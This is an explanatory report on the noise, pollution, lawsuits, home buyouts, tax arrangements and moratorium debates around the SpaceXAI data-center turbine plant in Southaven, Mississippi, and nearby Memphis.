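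A cheaper option would be to run the cleanest turbines first. Qiang and colleagues calculate that this could have prevented 20% to 34% of the deaths from NOx at June's level of demand. But the retirement schedule requires the turbines with SCR to stop before most of the others, so the average NOx rate of the temporary turbines still allowed to run will be about 16% higher in January.

If those turbines are the main source of the extra nitrogen dioxide, satellite readings over Southaven should fall well below their 2026 levels after the turbines are removed in 2027, even with the permanent plant running.

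## What have neighbors and local governments gained and lost?

Southaven's mayor expects the project to bring local governments and schools about $60 million in new revenue, and Memphis already collects millions of dollars in property tax from the company. People living near the turbines have suffered most of the harm, mainly from noise, and had little say in the decisions.

### The hum

Jason Haley first heard the noise while working in his yard in Southaven in August 2025 and assumed a neighbor had left a leaf blower running. When he came back from a trip a week later, the noise was still there, according to the Mississippi Free Press (2026). The timing fits the state's inventory, which lists 18 turbines on the site by the end of that month.

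In November, Mayor Darren Musselwhite described the noise to Mississippi Today as "mostly temporary construction noise that will go away within days". The noise continued, and by October 2026 he was calling it "a legitimate concern", according to EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026).

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. The decibel (dB) scale squeezes its enormous range into convenient numbers:

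level in dB = 20 × log₁₀(sound pressure ÷ 20 micropascals)

Twenty micropascals is roughly the pressure of the faintest sound a healthy young ear can detect. An extra 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, but most people hear it as about twice as loud.

This makes it hard to quiet a large group of machines by removing a few. If all the turbines were equally loud and equally far away, going from 18 to 69 would have added about 6 dB. Shutting down 11 of them in August 2026 would have cut the noise by less than 1 dB, which hardly anyone would notice. Halving the loudness would require shutting down nine out of ten turbines.

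### Why walls don't stop it

The pitch of a sound depends on its frequency, the number of pressure waves per second. A low note pushes a wall one way for longer before reversing, so the wall picks up more speed and passes more sound into the room. For a simple solid wall, engineers use this approximation, with mass in kilograms per square meter and frequency in hertz:

sound blocked in dB ≈ 20 × log₁₀(mass × frequency) − 47

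Sound gets past an outdoor barrier differently, by bending over the top, and long waves bend more than short ones. The table compares three frequencies, assuming a light house wall of 20 kilograms per square meter and a barrier that makes the sound travel an extra half meter. The figures are illustrative and were not measured in Southaven.

| Frequency | Wavelength | Blocked by the house wall | Blocked by the barrier | Subtracted by a standard noise meter |
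|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 Hz (a deep hum) | 18 feet | 15 dB | 8 dB | 26 dB |
| 250 Hz | 4.5 feet | 27 dB | 12 dB | 9 dB |
| 1,000 Hz (a whistle) | 1.1 feet | 39 dB | 18 dB | 0 dB |

Brick blocks more sound than this, but windows and gaps let it in. Low-frequency sound can also build up between walls that are half a wavelength apart. At 63 Hz, that distance is 9 feet, about the width of a small bedroom.

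Scientific American reports that a $7 million sound wall at the plant does little to muffle the drone in nearby homes, and the table suggests why. The wall blocks even less of the exhaust noise if the stacks are taller than it is.

The last column of the table shows a problem for anyone trying to prove a noise complaint. Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because the ear is less sensitive to them. A 70 dB hum at 63 Hz measures only 44 dBA. WPLN points out that a harp, a chatty office and a leaf blower can all measure 80 dB, although people wouldn't find them equally annoying.

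The time of day matters too. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026), a study for a different data center, describes a 24-hour average that adds 10 dB to any sound between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The EPA considers 55 dB on this scale low enough to protect health with a margin of safety, but doesn't intend the figure as a standard. With the 10 dB added at night, a plant that runs around the clock at a steady 49 dBA would exceed 55 dB.

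### The March 2026 acoustics study

The best-known finding about Southaven comes from a March 2026 report by the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates. Scientific American summarizes it as finding that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. The article doesn't give the method. "Could be" sounds like a computer prediction rather than a set of readings, and "times as loud" has more than one meaning:

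| If "four to 16 times" refers to | Increase over the background |
|---|---|
| Loudness as people hear it, doubling every 10 dB | 20–40 dB |
| Sound pressure | 12–24 dB |
| Sound energy | 6–12 dB |

All three ranges would be noticeable, but an increase of 6 dB is a nuisance, while 40 dB would be intolerable. If the background were 40 dB, the top of the first range would mean 80 dB, about as loud as a leaf blower, which is hard to believe except close to the fence. The study supports the residents' complaint that the plant is much louder than its surroundings, but it doesn't establish how bad the noise is at a particular house.

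It may also be out of date. The site had only 27 temporary turbines for most of that March. If the firm was describing those, the increase to 69 turbines by July would have raised the noise by about 4 dB.

### The noise lawsuits

Haley, Preston Herrington and Taylor Logsdon sued X.AI Corp., SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court on June 8, 2026. They want to represent everyone affected in Southaven and neighboring Horn Lake, according to their lawyers' announcement, Miner, Barnhill & Galland's *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI and SpaceX sued over disruptions from data center plant* (2026) puts that group at more than 10,000 people.

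The plaintiffs allege negligence, private nuisance (unreasonable interference with someone's use of their own property) and public nuisance (interference with a right the whole community shares). In the complaint, as quoted by the Mississippi Free Press, they say the noise "disrupts their sleep" and lowers the value of their homes. SuperTalk Mississippi reports that they blame cooling equipment as well as turbines, and describe a physical vibration along with the hum. They want compensation and a share of the companies' profits, according to the Miami Herald.

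The plaintiffs also say the plant breaks Southaven's noise ordinance. Residents usually call the police about noise, and the plaintiffs point out in their suit that MZX Tech gave the police department $1.4 million, the Memphis Flyer reports. The gift is awkward because the department hears complaints about the company, but it doesn't prove that officers ignored anyone.

Judge Debra Brown, who is handling the NAACP's air-permit case, is also handling this one, but the legal questions are separate. A plant can be a nuisance whether or not it has the air permits it needs, so this case could continue after the temporary turbines are gone.

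The lawsuit is at an early stage. X.AI Corp. and MZX Tech asked Brown to dismiss it, and the parties finished their written arguments on September 21. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026) found no ruling on the docket as of October 29. The plaintiffs probably dropped SpaceX as a defendant in August. They filed a notice of voluntary dismissal, and two weeks later Brown denied as moot SpaceX's argument that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

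Lawyers have also filed a federal class action in Tennessee for people in southern Memphis. Lieff Cabraser's *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation* (2026) says those residents complain of dust and ash on their property as well as noise.

### Buying the neighbors' homes

In September 2026, MZX Tech began offering to buy homes in Southaven from owners who agreed not to join the noise lawsuit, Ireland (2026) reported in the Mississippi Free Press. In its letter, the company gives no price and denies the residents' allegations, according to EconoTimes. Sellers have to sign a release of claims, which the company has not published. The plaintiffs' lawyers say they can't tell exactly which rights a seller would give up.

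EconoTimes also cites The Guardian, which reviewed a recording in which a realtor told a resident that the target was 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. MZX Tech has not confirmed either number. Property records show far fewer purchases so far. *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate* (Royer, 2026) reports three sales in October, and the Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI continues Southaven buying spree, but some homeowners feel 'lowballed' by offers* counts seven homes.

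SpaceXAI could easily afford to buy 418 homes. At an illustrative price of $200,000 each, they would cost about $84 million, or two days of rent under Anthropic's original contract. If two or three people live in each home, the buyouts would cover only about a tenth of the 10,000 potential class members. But the company could remove many of the strongest claims by buying the closest homes first.

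Until a judge approves a class action, a company can usually settle with people individually, although the judge can restrict misleading offers. Selling may be the best option for some owners. Musselwhite defends the purchases as an addition to noise control and the switch to permanent turbines, and says specialized workers who move to the city could live in the houses.

The price is a fair complaint, though. If the noise has lowered a house's value, an offer at today's market price lets the company benefit from damage it caused. Moving is also expensive for people who bought cheaply. Scientific American reports that Logsdon paid $79,000 for her house about 11 years ago, has a mortgage of roughly $500 a month, and doesn't think her family could afford to leave.

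Renters get nothing from a sale. EconoTimes cites a Mississippi Today report about one who received 60 days' notice after the landlord accepted an offer. The renter said neither the landlord nor the company had offered to cover the move. Another renter told Floodlight after the March permit vote that she and her husband would probably leave their apartment of nearly ten years, where they had hoped to save for a house.

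### What Southaven gets

Governor Tate Reeves calls xAI's investment of more than $20 billion in Southaven the largest private investment in Mississippi's history. But most of a data center's cost is computing equipment made elsewhere, so the figure is a poor measure of how much money stays in Southaven.

In January 2026, Musselwhite estimated that the project might create over 100 jobs and raise about $60 million for the city, county and schools, according to Scientific American. A hundred jobs is few for a $20 billion project, about one for every $200 million. Construction employs many more people, but only temporarily.

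The tax revenue matters more. Scientific American puts the city's own share at more than "$20 billion" in 2028, nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. That must be a misprint for $20 million, because the city's share can't exceed the $60 million total. A $20 million share would make the operating budget a little over $80 million, which is plausible for a city of about 55,000 people, and would come to around $360 per resident.

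If the $60 million is an annual figure, it equals 0.3% of the investment. American businesses commonly pay 1% to 2% of a property's value in local taxes. Computers lose value fast, which explains some of the difference, and tax breaks may explain more of it. Mississippi lets cities and counties accept a reduced fee in place of property tax on very large projects. The state also exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and from income and franchise taxes for ten years.

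These exemptions can be worth far more than the local revenue. At the standard 7% rate, sales tax on $10 billion of equipment would be $700 million. Mississippi might not have collected that money without the exemption, since the company might have built in another state. Still, a tally of the gains should include the tax breaks as well as the $60 million.

Southaven also gained 69 acres and $40 million for new city buildings in a land swap with MZX Tech. The cash alone equals about two years of the city's expected tax share. In return, the company got 51 acres at 8425 Tulane Road, which the police and fire departments had used for training. Strebig (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, reports that the company plans a data center of about 660,000 square feet there. This is probably the one Musk calls Gun Range.

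Southaven expects nearly a quarter of its operating budget to come from SpaceXAI. That dependence will make it harder for the city to enforce a noise ordinance against the company.

### What Memphis gets

In Memphis, companies often negotiate property-tax cuts of up to 75% for a set number of years. Mayor Paul Young says xAI didn't ask for one, according to Scientific American.

After the public backlash, Memphis passed a community-benefits ordinance. It directs 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects in ZIP codes within five miles of two of the company's sites. One percent is for environmental work.

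The neighborhoods' share for fiscal year 2026 was $3.3 million, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. A proposal before the council would divide it among nine projects, with $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help and $500,000 to pay workers to clean up the area. If $3.3 million is a quarter of the revenue, the company's total bill was about $13.2 million. The maximum 75% tax break would have reduced Memphis's total revenue to $3.3 million, the same amount that now goes to the nearby neighborhoods.

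That is a gain, and a better deal than the city usually gets. But the ordinance only earmarks tax that SpaceXAI already owes, so $3.3 million less goes into the general budget. At this rate, reaching the $100 million cap would take 30 years. Payments should rise as new buildings join the tax rolls, although older chips will lose taxable value. The environmental portion, 1% of the neighborhoods' share, is only $33,000. Even 1% of the whole tax bill would be $132,000.

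The turbines are in Mississippi, so the homes closest to them are exposed to the noise but are unlikely to benefit from the money under a Memphis ordinance.

### How the decisions were made

A few days before xAI's project became public, Southaven alderman William Jerome signed his first nondisclosure agreement. Companies use these agreements to keep competitors from learning their plans and landowners from raising prices. Because of the agreement, Jerome couldn't ask residents what they thought of the project until xAI announced it. He told Scientific American that the city has nothing to hide, but he would advise other communities to keep data centers far from homes and check their zoning first.

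Zoning gave xAI its easiest way into both cities. Southaven allows storage warehouses on industrial land and includes "data storage" in its definition, so a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts falls into the same category as an ordinary warehouse. Venard Asongayi, the planning director of nearby Olive Branch, told Strebig that Memphis's rules have a similar weakness. Memphis council member Rhonda Logan said Musk could come to the city only because the land he bought was "zoned industrial".

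Southaven's aldermen approved the design of the Tulane Road data center on September 1, 2026. Only Charlie Hoots voted no. He worried that the company kept starting new projects before finishing old ones, and he wished the city had a data center ordinance "because we don't have any control of it". He also described the land swap as an offer the city "couldn't really refuse".

Other officials make a similar defense. "It's hard for any community to just say no," alderman George Payne told Scientific American. He and Jerome say they will hold SpaceXAI to its promise to house the turbines in a quieter permanent building, though Payne admitted he wasn't completely certain it would. Memphis took the same risk with the recycled-water plant, which no contract required the company to finish.

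The officials are right that a small city can't easily turn down this much money. But they had more bargaining power before the company built, and they could have used it to get noise limits and deadlines in writing. Southaven could still bargain in 2026, as the land swap shows, because the company needed something only the city could sell.

Residents complain as much about how the company and officials treated them as about the outcome. At the February hearing on the permanent plant, no one from the Permit Board came and no one from xAI spoke, according to local reports cited by Scientific American. Krystal Polk owns a house across the road from the turbines, on land her great-great-grandparents bought. She says TVA sent representatives to visit her family several times before it built a gas plant nearby, but xAI never visited. xAI representatives have since stopped her relatives near the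 property to ask what they were doing, so she and her children now carry tax records to prove it is theirs.

### Attempts to pause new data centers

*Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Memphis council member JB Smiley Jr. decided to propose a moratorium after learning from social media that xAI was already building a fourth data center. Under the proposal, the city would have stopped approving new data centers while it wrote zoning rules for them. Existing data centers were exempt. Supporters told the Memphis Flyer that the moratorium was a way to control expansion on the city's own terms and was not "anti-business."

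In August, all 13 council members backed an 18-month pause on new data center development in the first of three required votes (Word In Black, 2026). The Memphis Chamber, which had helped attract Musk, urged them to vote no. Opposition to the pause was growing by the second vote (*Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*, Daily Memphian, 2026). A meeting in early October led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight (*Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, Gainor and Reiss, 2026).

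On October 20, the 18-month pause failed in a 6–6 council vote, though CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) gives its length as one year. The council then voted 7–5 to halt approvals for 135 days, or until early March 2027 if counted from the vote.

The four-and-a-half-month pause may give Memphis enough time to fix the warehouse loophole, since it can borrow from other cities' rules. But the pause won't hold SpaceXAI back much. The company can keep running its existing buildings. It can also build across the state line, as it did with the turbines, where the next city is a few minutes' drive away and wants the tax revenue.

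On August 18, Olive Branch passed significant restrictions on data centers, going further than Southaven or Memphis. The Mississippi Free Press reports that Haley and another Southaven resident warned the city council in Jackson, Mississippi's capital, about living near the plant. Jackson later passed the state's first city moratorium on data centers by 5–2, although the city didn't have any yet, according to Our Tupelo (2026).

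Cities that pause construction may face lawsuits. A developer sued Nashville over its temporary ban, and although a federal judge dismissed the case, the company plans to try again. State governments could prevent developers from playing neighboring cities against each other, but few have acted. According to a count cited by Scientific American, at least 15 states have considered restrictions or pauses, and about half of the proposals have failed. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large new data centers statewide, through an executive order.
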